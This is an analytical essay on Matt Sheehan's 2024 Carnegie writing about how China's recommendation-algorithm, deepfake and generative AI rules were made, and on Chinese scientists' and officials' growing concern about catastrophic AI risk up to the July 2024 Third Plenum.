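# Matt Sheehan's 2024 Carnegie writing on China's AI rules and AI safety

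## The two texts, their author and how he studies Chinese policy

China was the first country to impose detailed, binding rules on common uses of artificial intelligence. Its internet regulator finished rules for recommendation algorithms in 2021 and for AI-generated media in 2022. Matt Sheehan, a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, published two texts in 2024 on where such rules come from and how seriously China takes the idea that AI could cause a catastrophe.

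In *Tracing the Roots of China’s AI Regulations*, a paper dated 27 February, Sheehan (2024) argues that mid-level officials, academics, engineers, journalists and policy researchers at technology companies did the most to shape China's AI rules. Some of these people work inside the Party-state (the Chinese Communist Party, or CCP, and the Chinese government together), and many work outside it. He says top leaders sometimes give general guidance, but he disputes the assumption of many people outside China that the rules are orders from Xi Jinping and the top of the CCP.

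The second text, *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024), is an article of 27 August about a different assumption, that China is indifferent to extreme risks from AI. Sheehan writes that for most of the previous five years it was unclear whether Chinese scientists or policymakers shared the fear that future systems could threaten humanity. By the summer of 2024 he saw "mounting evidence" that they did. The concern had grown first among elite scientists and then, more tentatively, in policy circles, where a Party document of July 2024 called for oversight of AI safety.

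Both assumptions shape arguments in American politics. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, the first paper in his Carnegie series, Sheehan (2023) describes two traps for foreign commentators: dismissing Chinese rules as meaningless because Xi can ignore them, and using them as a prop, as when Senator Chuck Schumer warned against letting China "write the rules of the road". China's attitude to catastrophic risk has since become a more pressing question. In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears: America must slow down before it loses control of AI, but it can't unless China does too, and China won't, so America can't. Sheehan's August article addresses the claim about China only partly, because a government can fear an accident and still refuse to slow down.

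Sheehan reads Chinese and works from Chinese-language documents. From 2017 to 2020 he mostly compared Chinese and American AI capabilities. In an interview with the newsletter aiproem, *Matt Sheehan on China's AI Policies*, he said he turned to regulation in 2021 because he thought that if China stayed at or near the frontier of AI, its domestic rules would matter for safety and growth far beyond its borders.

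### The policy funnel

The February paper is based on a model that Sheehan introduced in the 2023 paper and calls the policy funnel. A problem passes through the funnel's four layers on its way to becoming a rule.

Sheehan's account of Chinese policymaking starts with events. A new technology, a new business model or a change in social conditions creates a demand for policy, while the wider economic and political situation limits what regulators can do. For generative AI, the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 created the demand. China's standing in AI and its growth prospects then affected how strict the rules could be.

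Xi's worldview and Party ideology form the next layer. They determine whether an event counts as a problem, and what kind. Xi micromanages some matters. He decided to cancel the stock-market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, and he tied himself personally to the Zero COVID lockdowns. Sheehan saw no sign of this in AI rules up to 2023. State media often describe Xi as directing policy in other fields, but they had not done so for AI rules, and the rules lacked the uncompromising character of his interventions. Sheehan also traced many provisions to think tanks and academics. He therefore sees Xi as setting the direction and serving as a backstop, since nobody will adopt a rule that contradicts Xi's expressed wishes.

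This argument rests partly on how little Xi had said about AI, and he has since said more. In 2026 he spoke in person at the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time. In *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, Sheehan (2026) calls the address Xi's most in-depth discussion of AI to date. Xi's speeches set a general direction, and other people still do the drafting. But Sheehan notes that people across the system will cite Xi's words to advance their own goals, in regulatory fights and even in grant applications, so even a general phrase from Xi can influence decisions at lower levels.

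Sheehan calls the third layer the "world of ideas". It consists of the academics, journalists, think tanks and companies whose debates produce most of the concrete proposals. Few of them will argue against the Party's line. They have almost no room to debate a subject such as Taiwan, but they had a good deal of room to debate AI in 2023. Sheehan suggests this was because the questions were technical and new, and ministries had not yet spent decades defending positions on them.

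Party and government bodies make up the last layer, where proposals become legal text. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) drafted both of the early rules. It is an internet regulator set up in 2014 as both a Party and a government body, and its main job is to control online content. It has limited in-house expertise on AI, so it consults outside experts. More than a hundred may comment on a single regulation, and some write parts of it.

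Besides the CAC, two ministries matter most. The Ministry of Science and Technology played a large part in the 2017 national AI plan, and an expert committee attached to it issues principles on AI ethics, but the ministry signed neither of the CAC's first two rules. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology signed both and supervises the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank whose engineers and analysts have worked closely with the CAC.

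In practice, CAICT leads the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a government-backed body of companies, universities and agencies. In 2019 the CAC had the alliance set up a committee to study AI's role in online content. Another expert body, the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260, writes technical standards that set out in detail how companies should comply with the CAC's rules.

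Sheehan warns against reading the funnel as a one-way process. He writes that rules "pinball forward and backward" between its porous layers, and that the order and weight of the layers change from issue to issue. This makes the model more realistic but also hard to refute, because almost any history will fit a model in which rules can move in either direction. It is probably most useful as a list of places to look when tracing how a rule took shape.

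Sheehan also wants the funnel to help predict new rules, which is a fairer test of it, and the record there is mixed. In 2023 he thought a draft of a comprehensive national AI law could come out that year or the next. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) reports that China instead delayed the law and kept adjusting its existing rules. He was right that the CAC's lead might weaken once regulation moved beyond online content. But he named the science ministry as the body that might gain influence, and instead the National Development and Reform Commission did. His 2023 survey of the important agencies does not mention the commission, which is the state's main economic planner. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, he later wrote that China's leaders made it the coordinator of AI policy, he believes in the second half of 2023, because they did not want to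 leave the subject mainly to a content regulator.

### Working backwards from a finished rule

Sheehan calls his method reverse engineering. He takes a rule China has already adopted, breaks its text into terms, concepts and requirements, and traces each back through the funnel to find where it entered. A distinctive term is a good starting point because he can search state newspapers for its first appearance and see what the writers were worried about. A requirement with no obvious link to the drafting agency's own concerns is also useful, since somebody else probably wanted it included.

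Sheehan draws much of the early history from state media. The CCP uses them to communicate its priorities, so he treats how often a term appears as a rough proxy for Party interest and the articles as a guide to the Party's reasoning. He then compares drafts with final texts. The CAC issued both drafts alone, but other agencies also signed the final versions, so he can sometimes match a new clause to a new signatory. For the period between the early media coverage and the drafts, he uses committee documents, chiefly a slide deck that the AIIA put on its website in 2020 to recap the first year of its committee on online content. He also talked to advisers who took part in the drafting and to an engineering manager at a food-delivery company.

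The evidence is weaker for some steps than for others. Most drafting happens behind closed doors, so Sheehan has to infer which bureau of the CAC led it from which one collected public comments. An earlier article that contains an idea shows that the idea was available, but the drafters may have got it elsewhere. For the protections for delivery workers, advisers named the source themselves. Elsewhere Sheehan mostly marks the link as likely, possible or unknown. The advisers are anonymous, though, and people who advise on a rule have some motive to believe that advisers influence it.

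Sheehan treats hearsay similarly in his later writing. In the piece on jobs, he uses two small surveys in which about a dozen Chinese policy people ranked AI risks. The impact on employment ranked sixth out of seven in early 2024 and second in early 2026. He calls the surveys "very unscientific" and points to selection bias. He is more confident that an outcry over robotaxis in Wuhan changed official thinking about jobs, because several influential people told him so independently. He labels a story about a vice premier's personal worries as rumour.

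Sheehan had no finished rule on catastrophic risk to analyze for the August article, so he worked forwards from scientists' papers and public statements to government documents, looking closely at the wording and position of single clauses. This kind of evidence can show that a concern is spreading but not what it will lead to, and Sheehan says it was still unclear which risks the Party had in mind and what it would do about them.

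### Safety, security and the word *anquan*

The Chinese word *anquan* complicates this sort of close reading because it can mean "safety" or "security", depending on the context. Translators usually choose "security" in the CAC's rule on recommendation algorithms, which requires some providers to carry out an *anquan* self-assessment. Sheehan reads these assessments as intended to stop content that was politically sensitive or that infringed citizens' economic and social rights. The Party's own English version of its July 2024 call for AI oversight uses "safety".

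Sometimes the word seems to mean both safety and security. Sheehan translates the name of a committee the AIIA founded in September 2023 as the Safety and Security Governance Committee, although the Chinese name uses only one word for both. Official translations don't make clear which meaning is intended either. The English text of Xi's 2026 speech describes AI as "secure and controllable" in one passage and "safe, secure and controllable" in another. Sheehan remarks that Chinese policy documents switch between "safety" and "security" without much logic.

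According to Sheehan, "controllable" referred vaguely in the 2010s to the state's control over AI technology. Explicit language about humans losing control of AI appeared in the early 2020s, and officials now also use "controllable" to mean control in industrial settings.

The most important distinction for the August article is between frontier AI safety and content security. Frontier AI safety is work on catastrophic risks from the most capable AI systems, such as loss of human control or help with making weapons. Content security means keeping illegal or politically unwelcome material out of what people publish or machines generate. A company could do well at one and badly at the other. For example, a chatbot that never mentions the Tiananmen protests may still help a user make a pathogen. The Chinese word *anquan* can refer to either, so a rise in official mentions of AI *anquan* is weak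 evidence of concern about catastrophe until someone checks what each mention is about. Sheehan writes "safety/security" where he cannot tell which is meant, and picks one word where the context seems clear.

### The planned third paper

The February paper was the second of three. In July 2023 Sheehan planned to devote the second to the rule on recommendation algorithms, and to cover the story of the deepfake rule and the fight over generative AI in the third. By February 2024 he had moved the deepfake story into the second paper. He now planned for the third to cover the debates behind the 2023 rule on generative AI and what they indicated about the future of Chinese regulation.

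That paper seems never to have appeared. Sheehan's website lists his favourite work, with the February paper first and several later analyses, but no third instalment. This list is weak evidence by itself, but no trace of the paper turns up elsewhere either.

The nearest thing to it is the July 2025 paper that Sheehan wrote with Scott Singer, a Carnegie colleague. They do not present it as part of the series, and they cover the generative AI rule in a few paragraphs. The CAC's April 2023 draft required training data and outputs to be true and accurate, a standard that Singer and Sheehan call effectively impossible. Scholars held roundtables and published proposals for softer wording, and technology companies, especially Baidu, lobbied quietly for similar changes. The final version, from July 2023, adopted many of the scholars' suggestions. This fits the February paper's account quite well.

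Singer and Sheehan, however, offer a different kind of explanation. They divide Chinese AI policy since 2017 into four eras and argue that the leadership tightens control when it feels technologically strong and loosens it when it feels behind or the economy is weak. Their 2025 paper is about the upper two layers of the funnel, whereas the February paper's most interesting material was about the lower two. The accounts are compatible if leaders decide how strict policy is overall while officials and outsiders work out what each rule contains. But the 2025 paper gives the top leadership a larger role, and it does not trace which scholar's or company's proposal became which provision of the 2023 rule, as the missing third paper presumably would have done.

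## Where China's first algorithm and deepfake rules came from, 2016 to 2023

The first of the two rules covers recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see next in news feeds and online shops and assign orders in delivery apps. The CAC published a draft on 27 August 2021 and signed the final text with three other agencies on 31 December. The rule took effect on 1 March 2022. DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, translated the final text in *Translation* (2022). The rule requires companies to "vigorously disseminate positive energy" and manually intervene in trending lists to promote mainstream values. Users can switch recommendations off, delete the tags an app uses to profile them, and get an explanation when an algorithm seriously affects their interests. Companies may not use customers' habits to charge them unreasonably different prices, and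 they must protect workers whose hours and pay are set by an algorithm. The rule does not use the term "artificial intelligence".

The second rule covers deep synthesis, the Chinese regulatory term for AI-generated or AI-edited text, images, audio and video. The CAC published the draft on 28 January 2022 and signed the final version with two ministries on 25 November. It took effect on 10 January 2023. According to the English text of the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) in AGORA, a database of AI policy, providers must verify users' real identities, review inputs and outputs, and attach a technical mark to everything their services produce. They must add a visible label if the content could mislead the public. A service that edits faces or voices must prompt its users to get consent from the people whose faces or voices are edited.

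Sheehan argues that the Party-state's worries about online content came first in both cases, and that most of the other provisions joined them later.

### Toutiao and the missing editor

Sheehan starts with "algorithmic recommendation," the term in the first rule's title. The term was rare in state media until late 2016, when articles about the technology's risks became more common and several attacked one app, Jinri Toutiao ("Today's Headlines"). Toutiao, launched in 2012 by ByteDance, which later created TikTok, was China's most popular news app by 2016.

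In December 2016 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the business magazine *Caijing* that his app Toutiao was a neutral platform. He said it matched people with what interested them, vulgar or not, and he saw no need to teach them values or appoint an editor-in-chief. Earlier that year Xi had demanded that official media serve the Party. On 23 December the *People's Daily*, the CCP's flagship newspaper, answered Zhang without naming his app, arguing that editors-in-chief were needed even more in an age of algorithms. From 18 to 20 September 2017 the paper's website published three attacks. It blamed algorithms for spreading vulgar content in the first and for trapping readers in an "information cocoon" in the second. In the third it accused Toutiao of copyright abuses and called for better regulation.

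Regulators then used the powers they already had. In December 2017 the CAC's Beijing branch summoned Toutiao's managers and criticized them for spreading vulgar content and running a news platform without a permit. Two days later Toutiao closed its social-news channel and changed its default to a "New Era" channel, named after one of Xi's slogans. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and the broadcasting regulator permanently banned another ByteDance app, for sharing jokes. Zhang apologized and promised to bring the algorithms into line with national values.

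Some of the complaints were justified. An employee of another news app told Sheehan that whenever monthly users dipped, the team put more sexual content into people's feeds. But he thinks the Party's loss of control over which news got prominence mattered more. The Party had largely held that control since 1949. Private media and websites had weakened it, but officials could still hold a person responsible for featuring a story, whereas at Toutiao an algorithm chose which stories to feature.

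This account of the motive is plausible, although the draft rule came more than three years after the download ban. The rule's text supports it, since platforms would have to intervene in trending lists, which is something like the job of the editor Zhang had refused to appoint. So does the CAC's official explanation, which warned that recommendation algorithms challenged "ideological security, social fairness, and the lawful rights and interests of internet users", according to an analysis published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The agency listed ideology first, but by then it clearly had other concerns too.

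### Face swaps and two hurried rules

Chinese state media first mentioned deepfakes, realistic fake images or sounds made with AI, in an August 2018 article about an American military project to detect fake videos. Almost all the early coverage cited American research. In February 2019 a user known as "Face Change Bro" put the actress Yang Mi's face on another actress in a clip from a 1994 television drama. The clip went viral, and he removed it and apologized within two days. In April a subcommittee of China's legislature announced changes to a draft of the civil code that would ban using information technology to fake a person's likeness. The subcommittee said "some ministries" had raised the issue, and it gave face-swapping as an example.

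The explicit mention of face-swapping is fairly strong evidence for this link. It also complicates Sheehan's claim that controlling online content came first in both cases, because he writes elsewhere in the paper that deepfakes first arose as a threat to privacy and people's rights over their likenesses.

Misinformation became a bigger part of the debate after Zao, a face-swapping app, appeared in August 2019 and topped Apple's Chinese app store within days. In November the CAC and two other agencies issued a rule on online audio and video. It banned the use of deep learning for fake news and required labels on "false audiovisual information". Sheehan thinks the rule was probably a "slapdash response" to the outcry over Zao, and its scope was vague. A month later the CAC issued a much broader rule that sorted online content into encouraged, discouraged and banned categories. It required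 platforms to make their algorithms favour encouraged content, and it required manual intervention in trending lists.

Chinese regulators often issue a quick rule, find its gaps and then issue another. DigiChina notes that the fake-news article in the final recommendation rule parallels one in the 2019 audio and video rule.

### From a committee to a draft

Meanwhile the AIIA committee that the CAC had requested in early 2019 was studying both technologies. For recommendation algorithms, it drafted a pledge in which companies promised to respect users' choices and spread "a positive and healthy online culture". It also wrote technical requirements, which by 2020 were the basis of a certificate for news recommendation systems. In January 2020 it asked companies to describe their software for making or detecting deepfakes. Sheehan credits the committee with helping the CAC learn about the technologies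 and try out ideas, but he does not trace any particular clause in the rules to it.

In December 2020 the Party's Central Committee issued a five-year outline for building a "rule of law-based society". Its long list of internet problems to regulate included recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Sheehan sees the outline as a success for the CAC, which had established itself as the main regulator for both subjects and got them onto the Central Committee's agenda. The timing fits, because both 2019 rules preceded the outline by about a year, but he gives no direct evidence of how the two items got into it. Someone who thinks leaders drive Chinese AI policy could reasonably start the story with the outline instead, since it was an instruction from the top of the Party.

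The political climate also mattered. *China issues draft guidelines for internet recommendation algorithms* (Reuters, 2021) reported that the CAC published the recommendation draft amid a crackdown on internet companies. Sheehan links that crackdown partly to "common prosperity", Xi's drive to narrow the wealth gap. He also observes that the CAC left much to self-regulation from 2015 to 2019 and became far more hands-on from 2020 to 2022. This is compatible with his view that Xi sets the direction and leaves the details to others, but the direction seems to have greatly affected whether companies made pledges or faced binding rules.

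Both drafts probably came from the CAC's Bureau of Cyber Rule of Law. Each seems to have gone to the agency's other bureaus, then other ministries, then the public for comment, and finally back to the ministries. The final version of the recommendation rule added protections for elderly users and dropped the draft's ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags".

The final version also gained an article against monopolistic behaviour. Sheehan attributes this to China's antitrust authority, the State Administration for Market Regulation, which signed that version but not the draft. He is probably right about the article, but the draft already forbade companies to manipulate rankings for "self-preferencing" or "improper competition" (DigiChina's *Translation*, 2021). The antitrust authority may have asked for that wording too, since ministries see a draft before the public does.

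### The delivery riders

The clause on workers is the best-documented example of a provision passing through all four layers of the policy funnel. It began with a change in the real world. By 2020 China had about 6 million food-delivery riders, and two companies, Meituan and Ele.me, controlled 98 percent of the market. Their algorithms assigned orders, chose routes, and set delivery times and pay. Competition between the companies shortened delivery times and lowered pay. Many riders were rural migrants without proper contracts. Strikes were becoming more frequent, and police often detained the leaders.

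Sociologists such as Sun Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had spent years surveying delivery riders. They drew on American work, including Nick Seaver's concept of "algorithms as culture". In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* used their research in a long exposé, "Delivery Workers, Trapped in the System". It described riders running red lights to meet deadlines, and one who saw a bus kill another rider but didn't stop because his own order was late.

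The article caused a public outcry. Ele.me let customers choose to wait five more minutes and Meituan added eight minutes of flexibility, but many commentators said this just moved the burden to customers. A leading television anchor demanded that the companies treat workers as "people, not machines". The riders' treatment clashed with professed Party doctrine and with Xi's common-prosperity drive, so it was probably a safe cause for officials to take up.

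On 7 July 2021 the State Council, China's cabinet, called on delivery platforms to improve the algorithms that assign orders and determine pay. Later that month the antitrust authority and the CAC led a group of seven agencies that told platforms to use a "moderate algorithm" instead of "the strictest algorithm". In August the CAC included a clause on workers in its draft rule.

Advisers involved in the drafting told Sheehan that the *Renwu* article and the outcry had prompted the clause. No other link in the paper has such direct support. Sheehan is inconsistent about when the clause appeared. In one place he lists it, as Article 20, among the additions made between the draft and the final version, but elsewhere he says it was in the draft. DigiChina's translation shows that it was Article 17 of the draft, and that the final version added an explicit reference to workers' rights to pay,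 rest and holidays.

The State Council, China's cabinet, called for much the same thing in a statement seven weeks before the CAC's draft, so the outcry may have influenced the rule partly through the cabinet's instruction. If so, senior leaders would have played a larger role, though the advisers could still be right about what first prompted the rule. Sheehan cautions, in a note to his diagram of the rule's history, that the lines connecting events do not necessarily represent causation.

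The pressure had some effect on the companies. In July 2022 an engineering manager at one of them told Sheehan that changing the algorithm had become a top priority. Meituan says in its public filing that its system calculates four delivery times and uses the longest. But Meituan has an interest in describing its system favourably, and anecdotal evidence suggested the work was still gruelling. The rule's fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan do not apply to breaches of Article 20, which the rule leaves to other laws.

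Officials were much less tolerant of riders who organized. Shortly after an Ele.me rider set himself on fire over unpaid wages in January 2021, police arrested a prominent labour organizer. Sheehan sees it as standard practice for the authorities to arrest people who lead unsanctioned protests while adopting policies that address the cause of the anger.

### How "deepfakes" became "deep synthesis"

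The Central Committee's outline of December 2020 used the word "deepfakes", but the CAC called its January 2022 draft a rule on "deep synthesis". That term had never appeared in Chinese state media before May 2020, the month the research institute of Tencent, the company behind WeChat, published a report on AI-generated content. The institute called it "amateur and unscientific" to use "deepfake" for all such content and proposed "deep synthesis" as a neutral alternative. It acknowledged the risks of fraud, misinformation and election interference, but advised governments not to rush into regulation.

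Tencent had commercial reasons to want a less alarming word, but Sheehan thinks the argument had merit because people in Chinese policy debates were using "deepfake" for a much wider set of applications.

In the summary of his paper, Sheehan credits technology companies with successfully "nudging regulators" away from the older term. In the body, he says more cautiously that the new term probably came from Tencent's report, but that he does not know whether the company lobbied for it or the drafters picked it up from the policy debate.

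The change may not have helped Tencent. Regulators had been thinking mostly about face swaps, while the report promoted many other uses of the technology. The final definition covers question-and-answer text, music, image enhancement and 3D reconstruction. Sheehan suggests that the report may have contributed to a somewhat less severe but broader rule, though he allows that the CAC may have planned a broad rule anyway.

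The August 2021 draft on recommendation algorithms already covered "generative or synthetic" algorithms and required labels on synthetic content in general, so the CAC was using broader categories at least five months before it published the deep synthesis draft. But the August draft came more than a year after Tencent's report, which could have influenced both drafts.

### The algorithm registry

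Sheehan considers the algorithm registry the most consequential feature of the two rules. A company whose algorithm can shape public opinion or mobilize people must file with the registry within ten working days of launching the service. The filing includes the company's name, the type of algorithm, its area of use, a self-assessment report and the information the company intends to publish.

The first public entries, in August 2022, contained little more than a simple description of each algorithm. A CAC user manual shows that the agency collects much more in private. Companies must list the datasets they used for training and say whether the input data include biometric or identity information. Sheehan reported in 2023 that some companies had to make more than five filings for a single app because each algorithm counted separately. Regulators may not have been able to do much with the information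 at first. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that CAC officials at one meeting with ByteDance understood so little of the technical detail that the company's staff had to rely on metaphors.

Sheehan offers two possible origins for the registry. In 2016 a student died after a bogus medical treatment he had found through an ad on Baidu, China's main search engine. At a forum about the scandal, the legal scholar Liu Deliang proposed a registry that would include Baidu's search algorithm. Without one, he argued, nobody outside Baidu could know whether it had tampered with results for money. The other possible origin is New York City, whose mayor had ordered agencies to disclose the algorithms they use in making decisions. During the CAC's consultations on the recommendation rule, one expert pointed to the city's directory of these algorithms.

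He leaves both possibilities open, and the evidence for each is thin. Liu made his proposal five years before the rule, and nobody is on record saying that the drafters used it. The New York story shows only that someone raised the example during the consultations. The CAC may not have needed either the proposal or the example, since Chinese authorities keep registries of many things, from construction projects to websites, and the CAC had created one for blockchain services in 2019.

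New York's directory helps citizens oversee their government, whereas the Chinese registry covers private companies and gives citizens some information about them and the state much more. Sheehan finds the same imbalance throughout China's governance of data and AI, where the rules give citizens meaningful protection from companies but not from the Party-state. For example, Article 14 of the recommendation rule forbids companies to manipulate trending lists to influence public opinion, while Article 11 requires them to intervene in the same lists to promote official values.

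### From a filing to something like a licence

On paper, the registry is not a licensing system, because the authorities must accept a company's filing within 30 working days if its documents are complete. The generative AI rule of July 2023, which the CAC wrote after the release of ChatGPT and issued with six other agencies, did not change this. Article 17 of AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires providers of influential services to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms under the earlier rule.

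Sheehan writes that, in practice, regulators began withholding acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe and secure. This made the registry much more powerful, but the change isn't visible in the wording of Article 17. His method of working backwards from a rule's text can therefore miss important changes in how officials use the rule.

In October 2023 the standards committee TC260 put specific tests into a draft standard. Less than 4 percent of the content in each training dataset could be objectionable, and more than 90 percent of a model's answers to sensitive prompts had to be acceptable. The draft also limited the share of sensitive prompts that a model could refuse, so that a company could not pass by making its chatbot decline to answer. A sample qualifies only if it contains none of 31 listed risks, according to the translation by Georgetown University's Center for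 Security and Emerging Technology, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*. TC260 issued the final version on 29 February 2024, two days after the date of Sheehan's paper, and a national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

In September 2024, Sheehan told the journalist Alex Colville (2024), in *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, that from 2021 to mid-2023 the leadership had treated AI regulation as a matter of managing public opinion and left it to ministries and agencies, chiefly the CAC. Starting with the generative AI rule, he said, the Politburo and the Central Committee wanted more direct involvement. This shift limits how far the February paper's account of the first two rules applies to later ones.

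He also told Colville that the CAC had softened the generative AI rule partly because other agencies objected to sacrificing the industry for censorship. He had expected the CAC to enforce it more gently too, but entrepreneurs he spoke with in Shanghai that summer convinced him that the agency was still constantly testing models and changing what counted as unacceptable content daily or weekly.

Sheehan expected less consistent enforcement of watermarking. He called the approach "classic Chinese regulation", in which officials write many requirements and enforce them selectively. He thought the CAC might punish a company that let an unlabelled disinformation video go viral, but ignore influencers who use AI copies of themselves to avoid recording new videos every day.

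## How concern about catastrophic risk reached a Party document, 2020 to August 2024

While the CAC was writing rules about online content, some of China's most respected computer scientists began warning that future AI systems could escape human control. In his August 2024 article, Sheehan dates the first signs of this concern to about 2020.

### The scientists' warnings

In 2021, Gao Wen, a dean at Peking University and director of a major AI laboratory, wrote a paper with six colleagues about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI system with abilities as broad as a person's. They argued that such a system might keep improving itself until it far surpassed human intelligence, and that without enough countermeasures the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic".

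In its abstract, *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2021) traces the danger to models that people can't interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and the difficulty of controlling a system with a consciousness of its own. The paper cites Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, which popularized the same worry in the West.

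The paper is not strong technical work. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on several Chinese researchers, calls it "rather meandering" and points out a contradiction. Gao and his colleagues propose evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give AGI human values, but in the next paragraph they write that this would be extremely difficult and that only a full emulation of a human brain would work.

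Sheehan also finds the paper's arguments "not especially novel". He cites it because of Gao's influence. Gao sits on several high-level government advisory bodies, and by 2024 he was still the only scientist who had led a Politburo study session on AI. That session took place in 2018, three years before the paper, so although it shows that the leaders listened to Gao about AI, it isn't evidence that they heard this warning from him.

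Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University is perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China. He spent thirty years at American universities, won the Turing Award, the field's highest prize, and returned to China in 2004. Graduates of his highly selective "Yao Class" have founded leading AI startups. Yao began mentioning safety in talks around 2020, and he spoke about it more often and more urgently in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. Sheehan told Colville that Xi had personally written to congratulate Yao on twenty years of work in China. But Sheehan had not seen Yao's name in connection with a Politburo study session, and he said that outsiders could only infer whether Yao's warnings reached the leadership.

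In October 2023 Yao and Xue Lan, an influential scholar of technology policy, co-wrote "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" with the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They warned that unchecked progress could end in "the marginalization or extinction of humanity" and called on big technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Xue's participation matters at least as much to Sheehan's argument as Yao's, because Xue chaired the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance.

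Soon afterwards Yao and three other Chinese computer scientists attended the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists. The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, produced a list of red lines that AI development should not cross. *AI Safety in China* (2025), by Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, lists five: autonomous replication, power seeking, helping to develop weapons, cyberattacks and deception. At the third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, the scientists proposed a way to enforce the red lines. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*, they wanted each state to have an authority that could respond to catastrophic AI risks, and developers to show that authority that they were staying within the red lines.

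Such statements may not all be sincere. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* allows that some experts may speak up to join a global class of farsighted visionaries. But it considers it unlikely that they are performing for foreigners, because many of the speeches it draws on were given in Chinese to Chinese audiences and not promoted abroad. This argument is good for the speeches but weaker for the October 2023 paper and the Dialogues, which make up much of Sheehan's evidence and which the Chinese scientists signed together with foreigners.

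Chinese scientists also disagreed about how urgent the problem was. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, Gao described AGI as a distant possibility. Yao and Zhou Bowen, the new head of the state-affiliated Shanghai AI Lab, argued that research urgently needed to shift towards safety.

### Counting papers and conference forums

Concordia AI's counts are a useful check on statements by famous people, which can give a misleading picture of a field. Concordia AI found that Chinese institutions published about 7 papers a month on frontier AI safety in 2023 and 18 a month in 2024. The number of research groups that had repeatedly led such papers rose from 11 in May 2024 to 24 in December. At the World AI Conference, 15 of 107 forums dealt with safety and governance in 2024, up from 10 of 133 the year before.

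These figures support Sheehan's claim that interest grew, but they have limits. The database starts in April 2023 and includes papers with a "substantial contribution from Chinese authors". Most of the papers are about alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend) and robustness, which includes resistance to users' attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Researchers have commercial reasons to work on both. A count of papers also doesn't show whether safety research grew faster than the rest of AI research. Wu Shizhong, a former head of China's state secrets agency, analyzed published papers and said in July 2024 that safety research lagged far behind. The monthly number of safety papers was steady during 2024, which Concordia AI takes as a possible sign that interest had levelled off after rising sharply.

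The forum count combines forums on safety with forums on governance in general. The trend also did not hold at the Zhongguancun Forum, another government-supported conference, which had no AI forum focused on safety or governance in either year.

### From scientists to officials

Sheehan thinks scientists have more influence on AI policy in China than in the United States. Company executives often dominate the American debate, while Chinese executives are less eager and less able to shape public discussion. Academics fill the Chinese government's advisory bodies, and officials consult them when developing policy. This fits what he found about the CAC's early rules, although companies lobbied too.

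In Sheehan's account, the first official hint of concern about frontier AI came in September 2021, when Xue's committee published six ethical norms for AI. One included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". The norms were not binding and came from a single ministry. Before then, Party leaders who called for "controllable" AI mostly meant state control of the technology.

In October 2023 Xi presented the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of China's principles for international rules. It contained almost the same words about human control, so the top leadership had now endorsed them. Premier Li Qiang went a little further in January 2024. According to Concordia AI, he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that human control over AI was a red line. The repetition makes it likely that the leadership took the phrase from the committee. But both men were addressing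 international audiences, and neither statement required anyone in China to do anything.

A few weeks after Xi presented his initiative, China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology and former AI researcher, to Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. China signed the summit's declaration on risks from frontier AI with 28 other parties, including the United States and the European Union. Sheehan did not treat this as proof that China's leaders shared the declaration's concerns, because the text imposed no new requirements and China had other reasons to attend. Chinese officials had often said they feared exclusion from international governance, and signing kept China involved.

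Companies did less than scientists. In May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, the model developer Zhipu AI became the first Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a pledge to put safeguards on large models. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, had also signed the Dialogues' statement in March. Concordia AI reports that at a Beijing conference in June, the head of the startup Baichuan compared AGI to nuclear bombs in its potential to cause human extinction. But leading Chinese companies published relatively little safety research, which Sheehan considers a notable contrast with American companies.

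TC260's February 2024 document on generative AI is mostly about content, but it also advises companies to watch for long-term risks, including deception, self-replication and help with biological or chemical weapons, according to Concordia AI's Kwan Yee Ng (2024) in an October talk, *AI Policy in China*. Sheehan's August article leaves out this advice. The document had no concrete tests for these risks, and when the committee drafted a national standard from it in May, the draft did not specify them. So the concern had reached the people who write technical rules by early 2024, but it was not yet a priority for them.

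### The Third Plenum clause

A plenum is a full meeting of the Party's Central Committee. The third plenum in each five-year term usually deals with economic reform. The most famous third plenum, in 1978, began the "Reform and Opening Up" that moved China towards a market economy. The 2024 third plenum ran from 15 to 18 July. NPC Observer's *The NPC and the 2024 Third Plenum Decision* (2024) notes that the Party published the resulting decision on 21 July and set 2029 as the deadline for its reforms. Ng considers plenum documents among the most authoritative signs of the leadership's thinking.

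The writer Bit Wise, in *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, counts only four mentions of AI among the some 300 reform measures in the Third Plenum decision. The one that interested Sheehan is half a sentence long. In the official English version, the Party will "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan translates it more directly as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system." His version sounds more like a plan for regulation, while the official one could mean something looser.

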